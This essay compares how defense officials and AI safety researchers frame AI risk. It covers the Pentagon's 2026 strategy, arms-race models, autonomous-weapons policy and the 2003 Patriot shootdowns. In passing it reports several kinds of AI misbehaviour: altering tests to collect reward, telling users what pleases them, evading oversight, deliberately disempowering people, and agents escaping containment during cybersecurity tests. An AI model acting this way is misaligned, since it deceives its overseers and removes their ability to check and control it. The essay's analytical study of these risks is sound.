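# How the national security community and AI safety researchers have framed AI risk

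## The two communities and what it means to frame a risk

Two groups of professionals have written at length about how artificial intelligence (AI) could do grave harm. The national security community takes in defense and intelligence officials, military officers, scholars at war colleges and security institutes, defense think tanks, and the companies that sell to the armed forces. AI safety researchers, or the alignment community, work in AI companies, universities and nonprofits and study how to keep advanced AI systems doing what people intend. Both groups have been writing for more than a decade, and they share a good deal of vocabulary: risk, safety, control, alignment. But they grew up apart and answer to different readers, and the shared words often mean different things. (Others write about AI's harms too, notably researchers in AI ethics, who concentrate on damage that existing systems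 already do.)

### The national security community

The Department of Defense (2018) described its job as deterring war and winning the wars that deterrence fails to prevent, in the public summary of its first AI strategy. (The Trump administration calls it the Department of War; "the Pentagon" covers both names.) Deterring an opponent means convincing it that an attack would do it more harm than good. That depends on the relative strength of the two sides, so people who think in terms of deterrence watch a rival's weapons as closely as their own, and they consider a shrinking lead dangerous even when nothing has malfunctioned. The rival was the Soviet Union for forty years and is now mainly China.

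Engineers gave the community a different habit, asking how often a system may fail. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace it to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later devised some of the first formal methods of risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should add no more than about a one in 10,000 chance of death per person per year, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, belongs to the same tradition. Under it, engineers remove hazards where they can, reduce the rest, and compare the remaining risk with an acceptable threshold. In this tradition, "safety" means keeping a system from endangering its surroundings.

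The national security community's most authoritative texts are orders. The Department of War (2026) addressed its AI strategy of January 9 to senior Pentagon leaders and the heads of the combatant commands, and gave many of them deadlines in days. The community's professional journals carry less authority. The Army War College has published *Parameters*, a refereed quarterly, since 1971 for military and civilian decision-makers and for teachers and students at military schools. The Army's *Military Review* and the *Naval War College Review* serve a similar purpose.

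The instructions in *Write for Us*, from the Army War College's online journal War Room, give a good idea of what this writing is for. The editors want articles of about 1,500 words that make an argument and avoid jargon, and they ask anyone who recommends an action to name who should take it. Authors who work for the Pentagon must first clear an article with a public affairs office. The editors welcome criticism of policy, though the clearance rule probably narrows what serving officers publish. War on the Rocks, a commentary website that former Pentagon civil servant Ryan Evans founded in 2013, has the motto "For insiders. By insiders."

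Companies also publish, and *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, an essay from the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, quotes a March 2025 piece by Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Wang predicted that AI would let its owner defeat a less advanced enemy before that enemy understood that the fight had begun. Scale AI had a Pentagon contract for AI-assisted military planning at the time. Wang may well have believed his prediction, but the readers he needed to persuade included his customers.

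### AI safety researchers

The AI safety field began with the worry that machines could cause harm without an enemy directing them. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, it grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and wrote about AI that keeps improving its own design. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized a thought experiment from a 2003 paper in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. No one in this scenario is hostile, and the machine doesn't malfunction in the ordinary sense, because it does the job it was given, but too thoroughly. This makes it an awkward case for people trained to look for an adversary or to count failures.

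Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, founded a center for AI safety research at Berkeley in 2016. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes his book *Human Compatible* (2019) as locating the central difficulty in getting machine objectives to agree with human values, not in intelligence itself. Also in 2016, the machine-learning researcher Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and several colleagues published a list of accident problems that researchers could study in the systems of the time. Most academics thought the subject "very fringe" until quite recently, the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer, and much of the work ended up at AI companies and nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

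AI safety is a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. The author's estimates are intuitive guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and some readers thought those for the big labs were too low. Even twice the total would be tiny compared with the three million military and civilian personnel the Department of War says it has, though few of them work full-time on AI risk. The organizations the post counts are also an odd mix. They include a security think tank at Georgetown University and the AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West work. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse "AI safety" organizations of stripping the word "safety" of its engineering meaning.

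Safety researchers publish on preprint servers, in lab reports, and on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, partly because it is faster. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that this is like three years anywhere else. Krueger collected the reasons that researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual machine-learning venues, and one was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

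*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes AI safety as a community held together by forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer's article warns that such a closed circle can mistake groupthink for truth. The warning carries some weight because Transformer is friendly to the field and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, one of the field's major funders. For years, safety researchers wrote mostly to persuade one another and the people who train AI models. Governments became a regular audience mainly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

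### Alignment, frontier models and agents

Both communities now lean on a few technical terms.

A system is *aligned* when it pursues the objectives that its developers or operators intend, and misaligned otherwise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "alignment" for the work of making AI meet intended behavior, goals and values, and notes that current work tends to emphasize behavior. That emphasis is understandable, since testers can observe what a system does but have to infer its goals.

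Misalignment can arise without a coding error. In reinforcement learning, a standard training method, developers reward a system for results that stand in for what they want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. For example, a programming system rewarded for passing tests may learn to alter the tests.

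A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, so only a handful of companies can do it. The Pentagon buys from them, and its January 2026 strategy requires suppliers to make their latest models available to the military within 30 days of public release, so officers and safety researchers increasingly worry about the same products.

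An *agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out a multi-step task with little or no human oversight, for instance by creating files, acting on websites or handing parts of the job to other agents. In an example from Project Ploughshares, an ordinary chatbot suggests when to visit Italy, while an agent books the flights and the hotel. The Pentagon's strategy includes a project called Agent Network, which is to develop agents for work ranging from planning a campaign to executing the "kill chain," the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

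### Four questions for any text about AI risk

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the standard account of framing in communication research. To frame something in a text is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that favors a particular reading. Writers can use a frame to define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgment, and suggest a remedy. In Entman's example, American news coverage during the Cold War presented certain foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, the rebels' atheistic aggression as the moral wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

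What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. When the researchers described the certain result as 200 people saved, 72 percent chose it, compared with 22 percent when they described it as 400 people dead.

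Entman also cautioned that a text need not perform all four functions, and that finding a frame in a text does not prove the frame swayed anyone.

Applied to AI, Entman's functions become four questions: what is the source of danger, what is at risk, how bad is the worst case, and who should act? The third question replaces Entman's moral judgment of whoever causes the problem, because writers on AI risk more often argue about severity. The first question covers blame.

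The answers below are for a typical text from each side. The national security text is the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, and the AI safety text is the discussion of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

| Question | Department of War strategy | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the source of danger? | Rivals who adopt military AI faster, and the Pentagon's own slow procedures | General-purpose AI systems, above all misaligned ones that can evade oversight |
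| What is at risk? | American military dominance | People's ability to control such systems |
| How bad is the worst case? | Not spelled out; by implication, losing an arms race | Nobody controls the systems, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible |
| Who should act? | Pentagon leaders, with AI companies as suppliers | Policymakers, who may have to prepare well in advance |

The strategy does mention alignment once, when Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The sentence ranks two risks and implies that moving faster is the remedy, but Hegseth did not estimate either risk or define alignment. The safety report says that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and it bases its case for preparing on how severe the outcome could be. Some of the difference in tone comes from genre,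 since a review of evidence can hardly avoid reporting expert disagreement, while a secretary issuing orders has little reason to include it.

### Differences inside each community

Hegseth's trade-off is now common in official documents. A later strategy for warships and Marine Corps units repeats it, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The official line was different in 2018, when the strategy summary stressed responsible use in keeping with the law and American values. Not everyone accepts the trade-off now, either. In the same winter that Hegseth told the Pentagon "speed wins," Colonel Patrick Sullivan, director of West Point's Modern War Institute, opened Modern War Journal's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026) by warning that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk."

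Some defense writers have borrowed heavily from the safety field. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists alignment and loss of control among the technical problems that security practitioners should understand. It steers those readers toward catastrophes that a state could still respond to, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, and away from human extinction, which it treats as more speculative. Official strategies are an uncertain guide to what practitioners believe, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) used a survey to try to find out.

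Safety researchers disagree about the boundaries of their field. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, is most concerned with an AI that knows its goals differ from ours and deliberately disempowers people to reach them. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found a much wider range of concerns and disputes the habit of equating AI safety with threats to human existence. But the review covered only peer-reviewed work, so it may understate the amount of writing on existential threats, much of which appears on forums and preprint servers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the simplest definition of AI safety, research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, conflicts with how people in the field talk.

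Each community lacks knowledge that the other has, as Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, described in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026). The labs lack classified intelligence about threats and an understanding of military principles such as proportionality, the rule that weighs civilian harm against military advantage. The government lacks the expertise to understand failures specific to AI, such as a model changing its answers to please the user.

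A few people have worked in both communities. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the Pentagon group that drafted the department's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons and now writes on AI at CNAS. Helen Toner worked for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), joined the Georgetown think tank launched with its funding, and sat on the board of OpenAI until November 2023. Paul Christiano went from OpenAI to his own alignment nonprofit and then to a government post testing AI models. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was running Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video, when Google withdrew from it in 2018 after its employees protested. The Pentagon then sent people to listen to its critics, and Neuberger credits that exercise with producing the Pentagon's first principles for responsible AI.

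## Falling behind a rival as the main risk

Defense officials already feared adopting AI too slowly before the 2026 strategy, but at first they also promised to be careful. In its 2018 strategy, the Department of Defense warned that failure to adopt AI would leave the country with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people," weaken its alliances and lower its standard of living. In a chapter on ethics and safety, the department also promised research into making AI systems less prone to accidents and unexpected behavior. In *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence*, the Center for Public Integrity interpreted the strategy as a reply both to critics who thought the Pentagon careless about AI weapons and to those who thought it timid next to its rivals, though officials did not say whether carelessness or timidity was the worse danger.

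Congress created the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. In its *Final Report* (2021), the commissioners wrote that the armed forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade, and that facing AI-equipped enemies without AI "is an invitation to disaster." They argued that people alone cannot react fast enough to drone swarms, missiles or automated cyberattacks. In the chapter summary, *AI and Warfare*, they asked Pentagon leaders to "accept higher uncertainty and risk" when pursuing new technology. But they also thought better testing would speed up adoption, because commanders would refuse to use unreliable systems and Congress would refuse to fund them.

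Defense executives have described even higher stakes. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that Schmidt has compared AI's effect on war to that of nuclear weapons, and that Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, argues that an AI arsenal could prevent a third world war. Both men, like Alexandr Wang, have a financial interest in the argument. Schmidt's companies make interceptors and attack drones that have flown thousands of missions in Ukraine, which also gives him more battlefield evidence than most of his critics have.

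### What the January 2026 memo orders

Hegseth's memo treats military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future," and most of its orders concern pace. The 30-day deadline for supplying new models is to be a "primary procurement criterion," so a company that can't keep up may lose the contract. The Department of War also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements," meaning rules that the Pentagon wrote for itself. The "blockers" Hegseth wants gone include test and evaluation, certification, contracting and limits on data sharing. He told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war." Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. (A separate order requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use.")

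Hegseth was blunter in a speech at SpaceX that month. He said that test and evaluation and other barriers "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences," according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In 2018 the Pentagon had planned to control the risk of AI through testing, but eight years later Hegseth was listing testing among the risks.

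The board cannot waive the federal statute that requires field testing of weapons under realistic combat conditions. It may not need to, because the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent and the office's budget by 80 percent in May 2025, according to Steckler. About a quarter of the people now have the same legal duty.

In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, criticize the memo for measuring success by how fast the Pentagon adopts technology and ignoring whether the technology is reliable. Most of the memo's text supports them. Hegseth asked for metrics of "deployment velocity" and usage, and for a ranking of projects "by speed and impact." But he also asked for metrics of mission impact, and a system that constantly fails should score badly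 on those.

The Pentagon has found it easier to order faster AI adoption than to achieve it. Hegseth promised in January that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join the Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, later that month, but officials didn't announce its arrival until August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Use of the portal has still grown quickly. Graham reported in September that it had drawn more than 2 million users in one week (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

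### The argument in premises

Hegseth's claim that the risks of slowness "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" is a conclusion, and the memo does little to argue for it. To get there, one needs roughly these premises:

1. AI will decide future wars.
2. A country that gets ahead early stays ahead.
3. Rivals will not slow down, whatever the United States does.
4. When imperfect systems fail, the damage is limited and people can repair it.

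### Whether AI decides wars

The American war with Iran in 2026 is the best test so far of what AI adds in war. Central Command used Anthropic's Claude inside Maven, the targeting platform that grew out of the drone-video project Google left. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) concludes that AI is now "at the heart of American warfighting." Steckler reports that, according to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, older image-recognition software had raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days but struggled to turn the bombing into a favorable strategic outcome. Steckler compares this to Vietnam, where counts of sorties and bombs were also a poor measure of success.

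In Ukraine, AI-assisted navigation has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from roughly 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, using a part that can cost $300. But the drones still need human pilots, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 in 2025.

Military planners have often expected too much from new weapons. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, in the *Texas National Security Review*, recounts how officials and contractors promised that electromagnetic rail guns would revolutionize naval warfare. The Navy canceled the program in 2021, after fifteen years and about $500 million, because the barrels wore out and ships couldn't supply enough power. Russia has fired hypersonic missiles at Ukraine without decisive effect. The article adds that people tend to overestimate a technology's short-run effects but underestimate its long-run effects, and AI, unlike the rail gun, already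 works in combat.

So the premise is too strong as it stands. A weaker premise, that a military without AI would fight at a serious disadvantage, is well supported and is probably all that advocates of speed need for their argument.

### Whether an early lead lasts

Industrial history offers some support for the idea that an early lead can last. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, notes that Britain and Germany, which industrialized early, more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by 7 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. But those gains came from whole economies adopting a technology over generations, which is very different from getting a new AI model shortly before a rival does.

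Leads in AI models have been short. OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that o1's release helped DeepSeek by proving that the method worked. Competitors can also train their models on a leader's outputs, and Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges that three Chinese companies had with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The United States has also copied a rival's technology. The LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that American forces used against Iran, is a reverse-engineered Iranian Shahed.

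Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the advantage lies in factories and in skills that are hard to write down. They also consider the strongest argument for a lasting lead in AI, that a system able to improve itself could turn a few months' advantage into an unbeatable one, but they doubt it because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is less dismissive and suggests that AI coding agents may already have started this process of self-improvement.

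If leads last only months, then falling a few months behind shouldn't be ruinous. Advocates of speed reasonably reply that a war may start during those months, and that armies adapt slowly. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to use them well. An essay in *Foreign Affairs* that CNAS (2026) excerpted similarly argues that the United States once had a long lead in stealth and precision weapons but will have no such advantage in drones and AI, so it must adapt faster or competitors will eclipse it.

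I see no contradiction there for the Pentagon's reformers, but it changes what they should speed up. In an interview with Rodriguez, Scharre called the contest with China an "adoption competition," in which the country whose military can best absorb AI will win. Better training and cleaner data would help the military absorb AI at least as much as a 30-day deadline for new models would.

### Whether rivals will slow down

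The NSCAI commissioners described China as "organized, resourced, and determined to win" the technology competition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." Both may be right, because adopting military AI and building a superintelligence are different projects, and evidence of a race to do one is weak evidence of a race to do the other.

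Scharre argued in 2021 that even the military competition was not an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires rivals' military spending to grow abnormally fast, by more than 10 percent a year compared with the usual 4 or 5. One estimate put the Pentagon's AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Applying the definition today may give a different result. American defense appropriations were about $1 trillion in 2026, and President Trump has requested $1.5 trillion for the next year. If Congress approved that request, the growth would far exceed Wallace's threshold, but AI would account for only part of it, and a rival's spending would also have to grow abnormally fast for the competition to be an arms race.

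Scharre worried more about the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe and they respond in kind. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense and later NSCAI's vice chair, gave an example in 2016 when he asked how the United States should respond if competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster than people, even if they decide badly. Each side may automate only to keep up, and both may end up with wars they can't control. Scharre therefore advised governments against announcing an "AI arms race," a phrase that Hegseth's memo uses.

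Graham reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." That is a fair objection to the United States stopping alone, but it doesn't apply to Scharre's position, which is that the country should keep competing, test its systems properly and look for agreements that also bind rivals.

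### The safety researchers' model of a race

Safety researchers also explain why competitors don't slow down, and part of their explanation supports the Pentagon's view. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

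A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are *n* teams and that none knows anyone's capability, including its own. They are all in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*:

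- Its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so it gains *εse/μ*.
- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. So it loses *ε/n*.

Teams go on cutting precautions until the gain no longer exceeds the loss. Setting the two equal gives *s = μ/(en)*, and the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ/(en)*. (If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, the teams choose complete safety.)

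When *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of *s* = 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If the two teams halve their enmity, they choose complete safety, and the probability of disaster falls to zero.

Knowing rivals' capabilities increases the risk of disaster, which may surprise people who work in intelligence. Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *Δ*. The leader can then maintain a safety level of at most *Δ/e*, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. For the two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, this knowledge raises the probability of disaster from 50 to 67 percent.

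In the model, a team that adds precautions on its own lowers its chance of winning, which an officer could take as proof that careful teams lose. But the rivals' haste in the model results from their situation, and it changes with the enmity between teams and the number of teams. The premise that rivals won't slow down *whatever the United States does* treats that haste as fixed. The model also has no wars, no second chances and no way to learn about safety along the way, and Armstrong and colleagues left out the case in which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

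A newer model, in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), adds time and learning. In it, three companies take AI from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if they race, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, and 69 months under a common rule, with a probability of about 4 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose other values to make the companies race at that speed, so the results are not forecasts.

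Two of Gan's results bear on the Pentagon's position. First, when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than it would under a common rule. This gives some support to the remark about unilateral disarmament, but also to seeking a common rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Second, delay helps only if researchers learn enough about safety in the extra months; otherwise it just prolongs the exposure to dangerous systems.

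### Whether failures are limited and repairable

Ukraine offers the best evidence that failures can have minor consequences. It has cut its testing and approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That works because the drones are inexpensive, plentiful and piloted by humans. In a war for survival, delaying a weapon can also lead to as many deaths on one's own side as fielding a faulty one.

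Mistakes can do more harm in more expensive systems. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, were short of time and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members, but the Pentagon kept the aircraft. Scharre notes that armed forces accept such losses as part of their work. Accidents killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the force.

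Rushing doesn't always save time. Lockheed began developing THAAD, a missile defense system, in 1992, but the Army didn't field it until 2008. Lockheed blamed years of failed tests on rushed development and poor quality control. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, a Navy captain delayed installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. The NSCAI commissioners had predicted that sort of reluctance.

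All of these failures, however bad, had limits. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, argued that failures of newer technologies may not. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he accepts the reasons for pursuing technological superiority but insists that superiority is not the same as security. A stronger military deters attacks but not accidents. New technologies also spread quickly to countries with lower safety standards, and a pathogen, computer virus or AI system that another country releases by mistake can do damage in the United States. Danzig expected the American national security establishment to lose control of what it creates "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways."

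CNAS's *Sovereign Agents* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. These escapes show that a failure can spread beyond where it starts, but not that it would be beyond repair. Past accidents can settle little about that second question, because anyone able to study an accident has survived it.

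### When haste costs more than delay

An invented example shows how much depends on the worst accident one considers possible. Suppose that delay adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a military defeat that would cost *L*, and that haste adds 2 points to the chance of an accident that would cost *C*. The expected cost of delay is then 0.05*L* and that of haste is 0.02*C*. Haste is the worse choice once 0.02*C* exceeds 0.05*L*, that is, once *C* is more than 2.5 times *L*. With the cost of defeat set at 100:

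| Cost of the accident (*C*) | Expected cost of delay | Expected cost of haste | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 | Haste |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | Haste |
| 250 | 5 | 5 | No difference |
| 10,000 | 5 | 200 | Delay |

Someone thinking of the V-22 will set *C* far below the harm of losing a major war. If no accident can do more harm than 250, haste is never the worse choice at these odds, and Hegseth is right. A safety researcher thinking of people permanently losing control of AI sees no such limit. So the two could agree on both probabilities and still disagree about what to do.

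The probabilities matter as well. If haste added only a hundredth of a percentage point to the chance of an accident, *C* would have to exceed 500 times *L*. If the potential harm from an accident has no upper limit, almost any probability can seem decisive, so safety researchers still need to give skeptics some evidence that the probability is not negligible. *L* may have no upper limit either. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America pauses, its people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.," and anyone who takes that literally will consider defeat almost as bad as the worst accident.

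Hegseth instructed officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war." A few months' delay is much more likely to cause a defeat during a major war than in peacetime, so officials who follow this instruction in peacetime will overstate the danger of waiting.

The example also assumes the United States can avoid the accident by being patient. If a hasty rival has the accident instead, Americans may suffer much of the harm anyway. Danzig therefore recommended working with opponents to reduce *their* accidents, through shared reporting systems, joint contingency plans and treaties. Such measures could lower the chance of a catastrophe without delaying any American weapon.

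## Weapons that fail and hit the wrong target

The Pentagon's oldest worry about AI is that a weapon will attack something nobody meant it to. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 to address the problem in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive is thirteen years older than Hegseth's memo and remains the Pentagon's main rule on weapons that choose their own targets.

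### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." Such a weapon does not have to learn or contain anything now marketed as AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys enemy radars, arguably meets this definition.

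A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. These can include a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. The boundary with autonomous weapons is blurry. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

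The directive's main purpose is to prevent *unintended engagements*, which are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. These result from *failures*, which the Department of Defense defines broadly as a loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform "as intended or designed." The listed causes include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Almost half are enemy actions: cyberattacks or tampering with the supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys, and other countermeasures. An excerpt from the Federation of American Scientists shows that the 2012 list began in nearly the same words.

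The Pentagon defines "minimizing" failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives." It does not try to eliminate them, since a weapon that never fired would be perfectly safe but useless. Chauncey Starr reasoned the same way, but he put a number on acceptable risk. The directive gives no number and has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee the setting of risk thresholds.

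Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior." They must also test later changes to the software. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended has to break off or ask an operator for more input. (The design must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment," a phrase that has caused a long argument of its own.)

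Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development begins, and again before the military fields them. Wide exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, and also supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the targets are objects rather than people. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and Congress has since passed a provision on notification of such waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

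Outsiders can't tell how much the review is used. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional study reporting that no weapon was known to have gone through it, and a Pentagon official refused in January 2023 to say whether any had. Perhaps none needed review, or perhaps the reviews are secret. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense (2023) found no major new limits on what the Pentagon could build.

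The directive also doesn't apply to cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of the 2023 update, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies covered them. So if a military unit had been running the AI agents that escaped from cybersecurity tests in 2026, Directive 3000.09 would not have applied.

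### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In automatic mode, it can select a target and fire while soldiers monitor it, and they can stop it only if they act quickly enough. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on March 23. The battery's software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery crew saw a missile coming at them on their screens. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired to save themselves. The shot killed the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

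A British board of inquiry found several causes. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had probably lost power without any warning to the pilots. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. The classification criteria were very broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq might have. The crew had trained to recognize generic threats but had hardly any training in recognizing false alarms.

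The next day an American F-16 pilot, believing that an enemy radar had locked on to him, fired at it and hit a Patriot radar. Nobody was hurt.

Commanders then told Patriot crews to keep their launchers on standby. On April 2, according to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a battery's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile, and a headquarters officer ordered the launchers brought to "ready." The officer meant that the crew should prepare, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. The interceptors hit a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Accounts differ on whether the software had misread White's aircraft or displayed a ghost track caused by interference between neighboring Patriot radars.

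The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's record in the war. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, which the board considered a substantial success. But its designers had built its automatic mode for heavy missile attacks, and in Iraq it operated among coalition aircraft that flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month.

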